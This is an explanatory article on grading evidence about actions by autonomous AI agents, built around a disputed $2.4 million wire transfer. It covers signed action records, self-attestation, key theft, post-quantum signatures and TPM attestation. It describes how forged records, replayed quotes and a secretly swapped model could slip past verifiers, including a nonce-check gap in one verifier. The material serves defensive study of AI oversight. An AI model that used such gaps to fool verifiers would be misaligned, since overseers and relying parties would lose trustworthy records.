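# Assurance levels for actions taken by autonomous software agents

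## What an assurance level says about an agent's action

An assurance level, which some specifications call a trust tier, is a grade for a single action by a software agent. It depends on what evidence about the action somebody has checked, such as digital signatures, proof of what software a machine was running, entries in a public log, or a human approver's signature. When organisations let software act on its own, people who had no part in an action need this grade to decide, perhaps months later, how far to believe the record of it.

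An agent in a company's accounts department might propose to wire $2.4 million to a beneficiary the company has never paid before. If a manager approves, the money is sent, and someone later disputes the payment, the bank will want to know whether the instruction was genuine, an auditor will want to know whether the company followed its own rule that a person must approve large payments, and a court will have to decide who bears the loss. All three receive the same action record, which is a signed statement of what the agent proposed, what the company's controls allowed or refused, or what the agent did. (Many draft standards call this a receipt.) They each need to know what the record proves.

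### Who is involved

The agent is the software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the kind of agent now in use as a large language model inside a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, the outcome goes back to the model, and the loop repeats.

The operator is the organisation that runs the agent, here the company. It usually also produces the action records, even though it may have the most to lose if a record looks bad. The approver is the person who approves or rejects this wire transfer. A verifier is the party or program that checks the signatures and other evidence, and a relying party is anyone who acts on the verifier's result, such as the bank, the auditor or the court. One organisation can fill several of these roles; for example, a bank might run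 its own verifier.

Even then, verifying a claim and deciding whether to rely on it remain separate jobs. Bu (2026) insists on this separation in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, an Internet-Draft (a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards). A verifier might report that the holder of a registered key signed the instruction, but the bank has to decide, as a matter of policy, whether that is enough to release $2.4 million. Bu's rules also forbid silently relabeling a result such as "indeterminate" as "allow".

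### Four basic tools

SHA-256, a hash function, turns data of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. Changing one digit of the beneficiary's account number gives a completely different hash. So anyone who has the wire instruction can recompute its hash and compare it with the one in the record, without trusting whoever computed it first. Because the hash depends on the exact bytes, "2400000" and "2,400,000.00" have unrelated hashes even though they are the same sum of money, so the parties must first agree on how to write an instruction down.

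A public-key signature uses two mathematically linked keys: a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer computes the signature from the private key and the hash of the message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. A valid signature shows that a person or program with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. According to *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), another Internet-Draft, a signature typically takes under a millisecond, so an agent can sign each operation instead of relying on one login per session.

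An attestation is a signed claim. For example, the authority that issues credentials to agents might attest that a certain public key belongs to the company's payment agent. The claim is only as trustworthy as the party making it. As Sharif points out, a compromised agent or a malicious operator can attest to anything, and the signatures will still verify. Platform attestation is a narrower kind that provides signed, hardware-rooted evidence about what software a machine is running or where a key is kept.

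A nonce is a number used once. Suppose a thief copies the signed wire instruction and submits it to the bank a second time. The signature is still valid because the message hasn't changed. If every instruction must contain a nonce that the bank has never seen before, the bank can detect the copy and refuse it. Alternatively, the bank can send a random value as a challenge, so that any signature over that value must be newer than the challenge. Bu points out that this kind of freshness does not show that the permission behind a message is still current. The manager may have lost the right to approve payments yesterday and still sign a fresh instruction today.

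### Risk, freedom and evidence

"Level" can refer to three quite different properties, so a reader who sees "level 3" in a specification should check which one it measures.

Neither the risk of an action nor the agent's autonomy determines the quality of the evidence about that action. Sending $2.4 million to a stranger is risky however good the records are. Reid and colleagues define autonomy as the degree to which an agent can decide on actions and execute them independently. An agent that must stop for approval before each payment has little autonomy, while one that may pay any invoice under a monthly limit has more. A company could tightly restrict its agent and still have no evidence except a text file that any administrator can edit.

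The remaining property is the strength of the evidence about an action, which is what an assurance level grades. Strength is roughly how hard it would have been to produce the record if the events in it had never happened. A bank may reasonably require stronger evidence for a larger wire because the risk is greater, but finding out how strong the evidence is still requires checking it.

Some scales grade evidence about the agent instead of the action, and these are easy to mistake for assurance levels in the present sense. Sharif's draft has five "trust levels":

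- L0: the agent has no cryptographic identity.
- L1: an issuing authority has signed the agent's credential.
- L2: the verifier has also decided to accept that authority.
- L3: the authority has verified where the agent's code came from, and the agent has passed an automated security scan.
- L4: a qualified party has audited the agent by hand, and verifiers must check for revocation.

These are useful things to know about an agent, but an L4 agent can still wire $2.4 million to the wrong account, and the mistake would not change its level.

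### NIST's identity levels, and why one scale became three

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has the longest experience with levels of this sort. In Special Publication 800-63, it tells federal agencies how to establish who is using their online services. SecureIDNews' *Level of Assurance changes for digital Identity get real* (2017) traces the original scale, four "levels of assurance", to a 2003 memo from the White House budget office. Under that scale, a single number determined a set of requirements that NIST listed as ranging from identity proofing and registration to authentication protocols.

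NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Grassi, Garcia and Fenton, 2017) dropped the level of assurance "as a single ordinal" and replaced it with three separate scales, each with three levels.

The first, the Identity Assurance Level, concerns identity proofing, which means establishing that a person is who they claim to be. In the 2017 version, level 1 required no link to a real person, level 2 required evidence that the claimed identity exists and belongs to the applicant, and level 3 required the applicant's physical presence. The Authenticator Assurance Level concerns login. Level 1 requires a single factor such as a password, level 2 requires two distinct factors, and level 3 requires two factors with a hardware device and a cryptographic key. The Federation Assurance Level applies where one organisation checks the user and passes a signed statement of the result to another. At level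 1 anyone who holds the statement can present it, while at level 3 the user must also prove possession of a key identified in the statement.

NIST (2022) explains that it split proofing from authentication because, under the old scheme, an agency that wanted strong logins also had to investigate its users' identities and then protect the sensitive information it collected. Some services don't need that information. NIST's *Change Log* gives the example of strong pseudonymous authentication, where a service may need to be very sure that today's visitor is the same person as last week's but not need to know the person's name.

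NIST also found that some adjacent levels in the old scheme differed little. The biggest difference between the authenticators at levels 1 and 2 was the minimum password length, which rose from six characters to eight. Level 2, implemented properly, combined a verified identity with only a password, a mismatch that the single level number hid. NIST called this combination illogical and noted that an executive order forbade it wherever personal information was involved.

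Ordered levels still work within each of the new scales, because NIST designed them so that meeting level 3 also meets levels 2 and 1. Proofing and login have no such relation, since checking a passport more carefully doesn't make a password harder to steal. The evidence about the wire has the same problem. Neither a well-protected machine nor a human approval implies the other, so any single grade depends on a rule for combining them, and that rule needs its own justification.

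NIST released revision 4 in July 2025. It keeps the three scales with three levels each, but redefines some of the levels. *Digital Identity Risk Management*, the part of the revision about choosing levels, also keeps harm separate from proof. An agency first rates the impact of a failure as low, moderate or high, then uses that rating to select assurance levels. The single number is partly retained, since one impact rating gives the starting point for all three scales, but the resulting levels can differ. For example, a low-impact service might start at level 1 for identity and federation but need level 2 for login because its users can access personal information.

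The revision is more a precedent for agents than a tool that can be applied to them directly. According to NIST's *Introduction*, "person" in the guidelines means a natural person, and the guidelines do not explicitly address authentication between machines or access to programming interfaces on somebody's behalf. The guidelines can help to grade how well the company knows its manager, but they do not cover the payment agent.

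### SLSA and the question of who could have forged the record

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification about how software gets built, comes closer to the problem of action records. It centers on provenance, a record of which entity built a package, by what process and from what input. The *Build* levels grade that record largely by how hard it would be to fake.

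| Level | Requirement | What forging the provenance takes |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | There may be no provenance to forge |
| Build L1 | Provenance exists, possibly incomplete or unsigned | Trivial |
| Build L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| Build L3 | The platform keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build steps | Exploiting a vulnerability beyond most adversaries |

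Even the modest step to L2 deters people with something to lose, such as an employee who could be fired. L3 is meant to withstand insiders and stolen credentials as well.

The same test applies to the wire transfer. If the payment agent can read the key that signs its action records, anyone who takes over the agent can sign false records. SLSA's L3 rule about signing keys guards against the equivalent problem in a build. The analogy is weaker when the operator is the suspect, because a company that runs both the agent and the signing system can secure that system against the agent without securing it against tampering by the company.

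SLSA went through a split much like NIST's. Its early version had a single scale, and the top level on SLSA's *Security levels* page required both review by two people and "hermetic" builds, which are sealed off from outside inputs. A project with excellent human review but an ordinary build service could not reach that level. SLSA explains that the current design has separate tracks so that progress on one aspect of security need not wait for an unrelated one. Version 1.0 covered only builds. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November of that year, brought back a track for source code.

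That track matters here because its top level requires human approval. Under SLSA's *Source* requirements, level 4 means that two trusted people must agree to every change on a protected branch of the code. They must approve the final version, and the system must show reviewers clearly what accepting the change would do. An organisation may also give a trusted robot a standing exemption from review, which is less reassuring. Human approval can therefore raise a project to the top source level, but it doesn't raise the build level. A high build level also doesn't show that the software is good, since a package built faithfully from bad source code can still be Build L3.

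### What to ask about the wire

Bu's draft limits what anyone may infer from a stored record of an action. The record is evidence for the statement in it, but not that somebody authorised the action, that no other records are missing or that the action ran correctly. In the $2.4 million case, at least five questions about the wire therefore need separate answers.

- Which key signed the record? A signature check answers this directly. Tying the key to this agent or this company takes a further attestation, and somebody has to stand behind that.
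- On what machine did the agent run, and where was the key? Platform attestation bears on this. Without it, the verifier has only the operator's word.
- Who approved the wire? The best answer is a co-signature, the manager's own signature over this exact payment. The company may instead have a mandate, an earlier signed statement that allows the agent a bounded set of future payments, in which case nobody need have approved this one in particular.
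- Is the record complete? Perhaps the manager refused the wire twice that afternoon and the company kept only the approval. A valid signature on one record cannot reveal that another is missing.
- Was the approval considered? The manager may have telephoned the supplier and read the account number back, or may have tapped "approve" on the fortieth request of the day. The two signatures would verify equally well.

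## What a verified signature on an action record proves

A verifier can run a short computation to find out which key signed the record of the $2.4 million wire. A mistake at any of its several steps can make a genuine record fail or let a forged one pass. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), an Internet-Draft, sets out one version of the procedure for software that sits between an agent and its tools and allows, refuses or holds each request.

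### Signing and checking, step by step

The company's control software first assembles the record's contents, called the payload. For the wire transfer, the payload includes the tool's name, the decision "allow", the time and an identifier for the signer. Farley forbids raw tool arguments in the payload for privacy reasons, so the beneficiary and the amount do not appear. The payload can instead include a SHA-256 hash of the payment instruction, which the bank can check against its own copy.

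Next, the software puts the payload into canonical form, a single agreed spelling. The records use JSON, a text format that allows many spellings of the same data. Two programs might write part of the payment instruction like this:

```
{"amount":"2400000.00","currency":"USD"}
{ "currency": "USD", "amount": "2400000.00" }
```

Any JSON program reads the same amount and currency from both lines. But the first line is 40 bytes long and the second is 45, so their hashes differ, and a signature over one line fails against the other. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785) sorts the field names, removes optional spaces and writes each number in one fixed way. Applied to either line, it produces the first. The scheme does not change text inside quotation marks, so it does not determine how to write the amount.

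Honest parties can still end up with different bytes. Msebenzi (2026), in *The evidence.\* Family*, another Internet-Draft on action records, describes several ways this happens:

- A field that is missing and a field whose value is "null" look equivalent to many programs, but their canonical forms differ.
- If a record contains the field "beneficiary" twice, many programs silently keep the last one. A payment system that keeps the first could pay an account that the verifier never looked at.
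- Much JSON software cannot store every whole number above about nine quadrillion exactly. A payment reference of 9007199254740993 may come back ending in 2.

Msebenzi requires a verifier to reject duplicate names and inexact numbers before it hashes anything. An optional field with no value must be left out, not set to "null".

The software then signs the canonical bytes with the company's private key. Farley's default algorithm is Ed25519, which is widely used and produces a 64-byte signature. Ed25519 hashes its input internally, so the draft forbids hashing the bytes first. An earlier revision contradicted itself about this, and programs written from different sections of it would have rejected each other's records. Finally, the software attaches the signature, the algorithm's name and a key identifier beside the payload.

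The bank's verifier canonicalises the payload it received again, looks up the public key and checks the signature. If somebody has changed even one character of a value in the payload, the check fails and the verifier must reject the record.

Msebenzi separates two kinds of failure. A record is INVALID if the verifier found a key but the record failed the check against it, for example because the signature did not match. It is UNVERIFIABLE if the verifier could not finish, perhaps because the site that publishes the key was down. Neither result counts as success, but the bank would respond differently to a likely forgery than to an outage.

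### Where the public key comes from

Suppose somebody alters the stored record so that its hash matches an instruction with a different beneficiary. The company's signature no longer verifies, so the forger makes a new key pair, signs the altered record with the new private key, and puts the new public key inside the record. A verifier that uses the enclosed key will accept the forged signature.

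Farley calls such a signature "strictly worse than no signature at all", because it gives false assurance. After a public test of an earlier revision exposed the gap, the draft banned enclosed keys. A verifier must now get the key out of band, through a channel that the record's author cannot control just by writing the record. The bank could store the company's key in its own configuration when the company becomes a customer. It could also fetch the key from a web address, as long as something independent, such as the site's security certificate, ties that address to the company.

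A web address inside the record doesn't solve the problem, since a forger can enter the address of their own site. Msebenzi's records may contain such an address, and in the current version they must also contain a fingerprint of the public key. The signature covers both, but someone who writes the whole record can choose both. The draft therefore warns that unless the bank has decided in advance which keys to accept, VALID means only that the records are consistent with the key presented, not that any particular party signed them. A verifier must also report which key it used and where that key came from.

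### What follows from success

If the bank has the right key and the signature verifies, it can tie this exact payload to the company's private key. In a dispute, the company might produce a record in which its controls refused the payment. If the bank kept its copy from the day of the wire, it can respond with a contradictory record signed with the company's own key.

A valid signature does not show that the payload is true. The signer's control software might have a bug that writes "allow" for every request, and all of those records would verify. A valid signature also doesn't show that the signer included every relevant fact, as Kainan and Hershman (2026) note in *Agentic process evidence*, a proposal from the software company JFrog for recording the work of coding agents. The signer might also have deleted other records, a problem covered in the section on hash chains and transparency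 logs.

Even an accurate "allow" does not show that the money moved. Farley treats permission and execution as separate facts and requires a second record, signed after the tool returns, for execution. A reader who confuses them may wrongly conclude that the wire went out because the controls permitted it, or that the controls blocked it because nobody can find an execution record.

The signature also doesn't show that anyone had the authority to send $2.4 million. The key belongs to control software, and the company's board may never have given that software, or whoever configured it, the power to approve such a payment. The payload can include a hash of the policy files that the software supposedly applied. If the company publishes those files, the bank can recompute the hash and read the rules, which might require a person's approval for payments above $1 million. But the bank must still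 rely on the company's claim that the software followed those rules.

### The operator as its own witness

All of this is self-attestation, because the company is making statements about its own agent. Msebenzi states that a verifier who holds the records can detect changes made after signing, but not dishonesty at the moment of signing. If nobody outside the company has a copy, even the protection against later changes is weak, because the company can replace a record and sign the new one with the same key.

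A second party's signature could help. For example, before sending the wire, the company might ask a payee-checking firm to confirm that the beneficiary's account belongs to the supplier on the invoice. Farley's format has an evidence field for such confirmations. Each entry names the firm and gives the kind of check, the result, and a reference to what the firm checked. It can also include a date and the firm's key identifier and signature.

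The difficulty is that the company writes the entry. It can type in a respected firm's name and key identifier without the firm ever hearing about the payment. Farley therefore allows the bank to count an entry as independent corroboration only if four conditions all hold:

1. The entry includes a signature from the source.
2. The bank obtained the source's public key out of band, and the key's identifier matches the one in the entry.
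3. The bank's own trust policy places that key under the control of somebody other than the signer of the record. At a minimum, the two keys must be different.
4. The source's signature verifies under that key, over the canonical form of the claim.

Suppose the payee-checking firm is a wholly owned subsidiary of the company. It has its own website and key pair, but the company's IT department administers both signing systems. The entry includes the subsidiary's signature, and the bank fetches the subsidiary's key from its authenticated website. The identifiers match, the signature verifies, and the key is different from the company's, so every computational check passes.

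The entry still fails on separate control. An administrator could invent a payee check, sign it with the subsidiary's key, and then sign the record with the company's key, so the company could have produced all the evidence in the entry by itself. Under Farley's rules, this is self-attestation and must not raise the bank's confidence in the decision.

No program could determine from the record who controls the key. The bank needs outside information, such as ownership filings, a contract or an audit of who can use the key. If it can't find out, the draft tells it to assume self-attestation, which is a sensible default but leaves the bank to decide how much separation is enough. An unrelated firm that keeps its key in a cloud account run by the company should fail, because the company's administrators could use the key. A firm that earns most of its income from the company could pass, because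 the condition concerns control of the key and not the firm's incentives. The four conditions make it harder for the company to fake a second opinion, but they can't rule out collusion.

An entry that meets all four conditions can still be unrelated to the record it appears in. The firm signs only the kind of check, the result, the reference and any date, and nothing from the surrounding record, so the company can legitimately reuse one signed check in many records. It could also attach a genuine check from March to a November wire to a different account. The bank has to compare the reference with the beneficiary in the instruction, and then decide whether a check from March is recent enough.

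### Live permissions and old records

A thief can also reuse an entire record. Farley's records have a timestamp, but the format does not require a nonce. When someone presents a record as permission for a current action, the draft recommends that the verifier reject it if it is unreasonably old, with a default limit of 24 hours. That limit would not stop a thief who submits a copy within 24 hours. To catch the copy, the bank needs either a nonce in the payload, which the draft permits, or its own list of the records it has already acted on.

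An auditor who examines the wire two years later needs different checks. Every record in the file would fail the 24-hour limit, so Farley tells verifiers not to apply an age limit to archives and to report the record's age instead. The draft has the verifier compare the policy hash with the policy in force at the time of checking. That makes sense before the bank releases money, but an auditor would want the policy that was in force on the day of the wire.

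The bank and the auditor cannot simply trust the date on a record, because the company's own software writes it. In December the company could sign a record dated 3 November, and the signature would verify. The Msebenzi draft forbids verifiers to treat the timestamp as evidence of when an action happened. Each record in that draft also contains its session, its position and a hash of the previous record, so a verifier can detect when a record has been moved into another session. Someone could still present an entire old session as new. The company needs an outsider, such as the operator of a public log, to show when a record existed.

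### Stolen keys

Whoever steals the company's signing key can sign any record and give it any date. Farley notes that a theft makes every record signed with that key suspect, including the genuine ones. The draft advises companies to replace their keys regularly and publish each key's validity period. Short validity periods limit how many records depend on one key but don't stop a thief from choosing a date inside the period.

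The theft also leaves the company with an awkward choice about the public key. Msebenzi advises operators to keep old public keys available for as long as anybody may need to check the records signed under them. If the company withdraws the stolen key, its honest records become UNVERIFIABLE. If it leaves the key in place, the thief's forgeries come out as VALID. The way out is independent evidence that a record existed before the theft, such as the bank's own dated copy. Companies therefore have to arrange that evidence in advance, since they cannot create it afterwards. (Protecting the keys of human approvers raises further problems, which the section on co-signatures covers.)

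### Ageing algorithms

Breaking a signature algorithm is like stealing every key that uses it. Ed25519 and ES256, the older alternative in Farley's draft, both depend on elliptic curves, which make it impractical to work out a private key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could work it out. Anyone with such a machine in 2036 could forge a company record dated 2026, so a court would have little reason to believe genuine records from that time.

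Hashes should resist quantum attacks better than signatures. Farley estimates that even a quantum computer would need roughly 2^128 steps to find an input that matches a given SHA-256 hash, which remains infeasible. So if the bank stores the hash of the wire's record today, it can still recognise the genuine record once the signature no longer proves anything.

The longer-term answer is post-quantum signatures, which should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* describes two that NIST standardised in August 2024. ML-DSA relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Farley recommends the ML-DSA-65 version of ML-DSA for new deployments and lets one series of records mix algorithms, with each record checked under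 its own. Msebenzi's current record type accepts only Ed25519, so switching to a post-quantum signature would require a new record type.

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published results, found by one of its internal models, that are directly relevant to ML-DSA. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices, the kind ML-DSA uses. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows far more slowly with the size of the problem than the exponential rate cryptographers want. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, reported in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that at the sizes people use, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already impractical. Panel member Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM said in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten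 post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs against the weakest versions of the standards.

So the result weakens the case for relying on ML-DSA alone for decades, though it doesn't make ML-DSA signatures forgeable. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, but it isn't known whether they will reduce the computing resources needed at practical sizes. Earlier, in July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* reports that NIST then dropped HAWK from consideration.

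Despite the lattice result, the official advice is to move to post-quantum signatures faster. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their transition. CIRG also recommends continuing, since a quantum computer could break today's algorithms with far fewer resources than the new attack requires.

The signature algorithms now in use may have a more urgent problem. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, distinguishes the published lattice papers from findings that AI companies disclosed privately to the US government. On 2 December US agencies confirmed that the private findings affect some cryptography now in use, but they did not name the algorithms and saw no immediate, widespread threat. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda infers from the government's guidance that the discovery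 may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. According to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from one such curve, P-256. ES256 signatures use P-256. Ed25519 uses a different curve of about the same size, and no public information shows whether the finding applies to it.

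Some of CIRG's advice is not straightforward to apply to action records. The panel recommends the highest security level that an application can support, while Farley's August draft recommends the middle of ML-DSA's three levels. The panel also encourages hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. A company could sign each record with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, and a verifier that required both signatures would be safe unless both schemes failed. But Farley's envelope has room for only one signature, so a hybrid would need a change to the format or a combined algorithm with its own name.

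Everyone involved also recommends cryptographic agility, which NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines as the capabilities needed to replace and adapt algorithms while preserving security and ongoing operations. Agility protects records that a company has yet to sign, but by itself it doesn't protect the wire's record, which already has an Ed25519 signature. While Ed25519 is still secure, the company could have an outside party add a post-quantum signature over the whole record, including the old signature. Anyone who trusts that party could then see that the record existed before forgery became possible.

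The official deadlines leave some time for this, though perhaps less than planned. A US executive order from June 2026 requires post-quantum signatures on designated high-value federal systems by the end of 2031, Biometric Update reports. The target for remaining federal systems is 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. NIST plans to retire the older algorithms earlier than scheduled but has not yet published new dates.

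## Evidence about the hardware and software the agent runs on

Suppose the company has told its bank that the payment agent runs a particular model, tested by an outside firm, behind a filter that blocks payments to unknown beneficiaries. Shortly before the $2.4 million wire, someone at the company swaps in a cheaper model and turns off the filter. The signing key hasn't changed, so every record still verifies, and the bank has only the company's word for what software was using the key. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) starts from this problem.

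Platform attestation moves the question to hardware that the company did not build and, ideally, cannot tamper with.

### How a machine measures itself

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the IETF as RFC 9334) provides the standard vocabulary. The attester is the machine under examination. It produces evidence, a set of claims about its own state. The verifier compares those claims with reference values, the measurements expected from a machine in good order, and issues an attestation result. The relying party, here the bank, uses the result to decide what to do. An endorser, typically the hardware manufacturer, vouches to the verifier that the attester can measure and sign reliably.

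To measure a program is to hash it. Many laptops and servers keep the hashes in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with registers that software cannot simply overwrite. Software can only extend a register, which works like this:

```
new value = SHA-256(old value followed by measurement)
```

The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. When the machine starts, each component measures the next one before starting it. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can then measure the agent's software. A malicious kernel could report false measurements for whatever comes after it, but it can't remove its own hash, because the bootloader has already added it.

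The TPM only records measurements that other components send it. The first code in the chain is therefore unmeasured, and the verifier relies on the endorser to vouch for it.

On request, the TPM signs the register values and a few bytes that the requester supplies, using an attestation key that stays inside the chip. The result is called a quote.

Some processors offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave, which shields a running program from the rest of the machine. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes it as separating who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data. A cloud provider can run the machine without seeing the customer's computation, and the TEE can sign an attestation that it ran the code the customer wanted.

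Hardware vendors report evidence about a device's hardware and software in different formats. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, RFC 9711) defines a common one. Its simplest example has five claims: a nonce, a serial number, a manufacturer number, a software name ("Acme IoT OS") and a version ("3.1.4"). A name and version are weaker evidence than a hash, since a modified program can keep the same name and version. Tokens can also include measurements, and *EAT Measured Component* (Frost, 2026) provides a standard format for them.

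A correctly formatted attestation token may still be poor evidence, because RFC 9711 makes no claim mandatory and allows the attestation key to be stored in a TPM or protected only by simple software defenses. The bank has to find out how the key is protected.

### Following one nonce

The bank wants evidence of the machine's current state. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model, it can get this by sending the machine a nonce, a number used only once, which the machine includes in the evidence it returns.

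1. The agent asks the bank to send the wire. The bank asks its verifier for a nonce, and the verifier generates 12 random bytes, which it writes as "MIDBNH28iioisjPy". (This is the nonce in the RFC 9711 example. The standard requires at least 64 bits of randomness, and 12 bytes give 96.)
2. The bank passes the nonce to the company's machine.
3. The machine has its TPM sign the nonce together with the register values, and returns the quote as evidence.
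4. The bank forwards the evidence to the verifier without having to interpret it.
5. The verifier checks that the signature comes from a key the manufacturer endorses, that the nonce is the one it issued, and that the measurements match the reference values. It then sends the bank a signed result.
6. The bank applies its own policy to the result. If too much time has passed since it relayed the nonce, it starts again.

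In the alternative passport model, the company takes its evidence to a verifier and then shows the result to any number of banks. This saves work, but each bank needs its own nonce to tell whether the company is presenting the result now or somebody is replaying an old presentation.

A matching nonce shows that the signature is new, but it doesn't show when the machine took the measurements. The hashes may date from the last restart, three weeks ago, and an attacker could have altered the program in memory since then without changing them. Birkholz and colleagues make the signer responsible for ensuring that old values still hold, which gives the bank little assurance if it distrusts the signer.

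If the company supplies the reference values, a match shows only that the machine fits the company's own description, and the company could describe the cheaper model. The firm that tested the original model would be a better source. It could publish the model's hash for the bank's verifier to use.

### Four levels of protection for an agent's keys

Banks and other services would prefer not to support every vendor's attestation format. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a separate program that holds the agent's keys, signs on its behalf and converts the platform's evidence into a token with one of four levels. A verifier appraises the evidence behind the level.

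| Level | What protects the key | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Software only | A key held by an ordinary program |
| AL1 | A platform keystore without hardware isolation, or only a cloud workload identity | An identity that a cloud provider assigns to a running program |
| AL2 | Dedicated secure hardware, with no isolation of the host's software | TPM 2.0, Apple's Secure Enclave, Android StrongBox |
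| AL3 | A TEE that also isolates the agent's code, with a measured runtime | AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX, AWS Nitro, Arm CCA |

A service can then base its policy on levels. In Ganesan's example, a software registry requires AL2 and human approval before an agent may publish a package.

Like Sharif's trust levels, these levels do not grade individual payments. They also combine two properties, since the scale concerns key custody up to AL2 and AL3 adds evidence about the code. At AL2, malware on a laptop can't copy the key, but it can try to request a signature from the chip. Ganesan's authenticator refuses requests from processes it didn't launch. However, that check is software that an administrator could defeat, and most desktop operating systems cannot attest which process made a request.

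The swapped model could therefore go unnoticed at AL2. A TPM can supply measurements of the host, as in the nonce exchange, but AL2 requires only hardware that protects the key.

Ganesan expects agents on developers' laptops to reach AL2 and agents in confidential cloud environments to reach AL3. In the cloud, a key service releases keys only if the environment's measurements match the expected ones. When a session moves from laptop to cloud, the cloud agent gets a new credential, and the laptop's key stays on the laptop. If an older service accepts only ordinary access tokens, the authenticator can obtain one, but it then records the action at AL1 or lower, regardless of the hardware.

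Nobody has fully built this system. Ganesan analyses the design informally against a list of attackers and judges how it would have fared in five real incidents, but reports no measurements of performance or usability. The analysis excludes attackers with administrator rights on a developer's machine and physical attacks on secure hardware. These exclusions are reasonable for a developer worried about malware, but less so for a bank in dispute with the company, because the company administers its own machines.

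### Authorised but contested

Even good evidence about a machine may not show that the wire transfer came from that machine. The company could use one compliant server to answer attestation requests and run the payment agent on another.

To close this gap, Sokolov binds the outcome to the TPM's quote. When the agent's software records an outcome, it hashes that outcome and includes the hash, along with the verifier's nonce, in the data that the TPM signs in its quote. If someone later substitutes a different outcome, its hash will not match the one in the quote.

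The verifier then reports a pair of verdicts. One concerns authorisation and comes from the action record and the applicable policy. The action is Authorised if it had valid approval at the time, Unauthorised if it did not, and Indeterminate if the record is too incomplete to tell. The other concerns the platform:

- Attested: the evidence is current and matches the reference values.
- Contested: the machine supplied evidence, and the evidence contradicts the reference values.
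- Expired: the evidence is stale, or something it depends on, such as a key or an endorsement, has lapsed.

All nine combinations are possible. Suppose the manager's approval of the wire is genuine and the payment is within policy, so the first verdict is Authorised. The TPM's signature is valid and the nonce is right, but the register that should contain the tested model's hash has a different value, so the second verdict is Contested. An auditor who looked only at the action record would find nothing wrong.

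If the bank still has the money, it should probably hold the wire and ask the company for an explanation. There may be an innocent one, such as a routine update installed before the testing firm published a new reference value. Or the company might have swapped the model to save money. The bank can't tell from the verdict which happened, although separate registers for the model and the filter would at least show which of them had changed.

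The company's claim about which software prepared the payment has failed, but the payment itself may still have been right, even if the money has already gone. The manager may have checked the beneficiary carefully and approved the correct wire. An unauthorised payment from a fully attested machine would call for a very different response. If the verifier merged the two verdicts into one medium grade, the bank could not tell from the grade which response was needed.

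The vocabulary has no term for a company that sends no platform evidence. The draft standard it is based on has a separate tier for appraisals in which the verifier makes no assertion, but Sokolov does not map that tier to any of the three platform verdicts. The bank therefore needs its own rule, which should treat missing evidence at least as severely as Contested, because otherwise a company with a swapped model would do better to withhold its evidence.

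Sokolov tested the scheme on one workstation with an emulated TPM and a minimal verifier. Fresh evidence from a good state produced the result Attested, a changed digest in the model's register produced Contested, and an old quote under a new nonce produced Expired. The verifier rejected a forged outcome presented with a valid quote.

The experiment shows that the protocol can distinguish these cases. It used an emulated TPM, which is software, so it didn't test any hardware. The "model" was a labelled digest, not the hash of a real model file, and the test record was set up to be authorised, so the run covered only three of the nine combinations.

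### A verifier that accepted old evidence

That first verifier was a stand-in with a few checks. A follow-up, *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026), used Project Veraison, a community-maintained open-source verifier. The TPM was again an emulator.

Veraison handled the first three tests correctly. It rated good evidence "affirming", and it rated evidence "contraindicated" when the outcome had been swapped or a single byte of the signed data had been flipped. But when Sokolov replayed an old quote in a new session, Veraison still rated it "affirming".

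This happened because Veraison's general framework creates a nonce for each session but leaves checking the evidence to a separate component for each type of hardware. The component Sokolov tested, tpm-enacttrust, checked the signature and the register values but never compared the nonces. The framework then copied the session's nonce into the result, so a reader could easily have assumed it had been checked.

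Anyone who captured one valid quote from the company's machine could therefore have presented it again weeks later, after the company had swapped the model. The quote would have passed as long as the verifier's reference values and key for that machine stayed the same.

Sokolov also read the source code of four other components. The other TPM component, parsec-tpm, does not compare the nonces either, though Sokolov did not run it to confirm this. The three for other platforms, including AMD's SEV-SNP, do compare them.

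The repair adds one line that makes the nonce inside the quote available to Veraison's policy engine, and a short policy that compares that nonce with the session's. Sokolov installed both and submitted the same quote, byte for byte, in two sessions. The result was "affirming" in the quote's own session and "contraindicated" in a later one.

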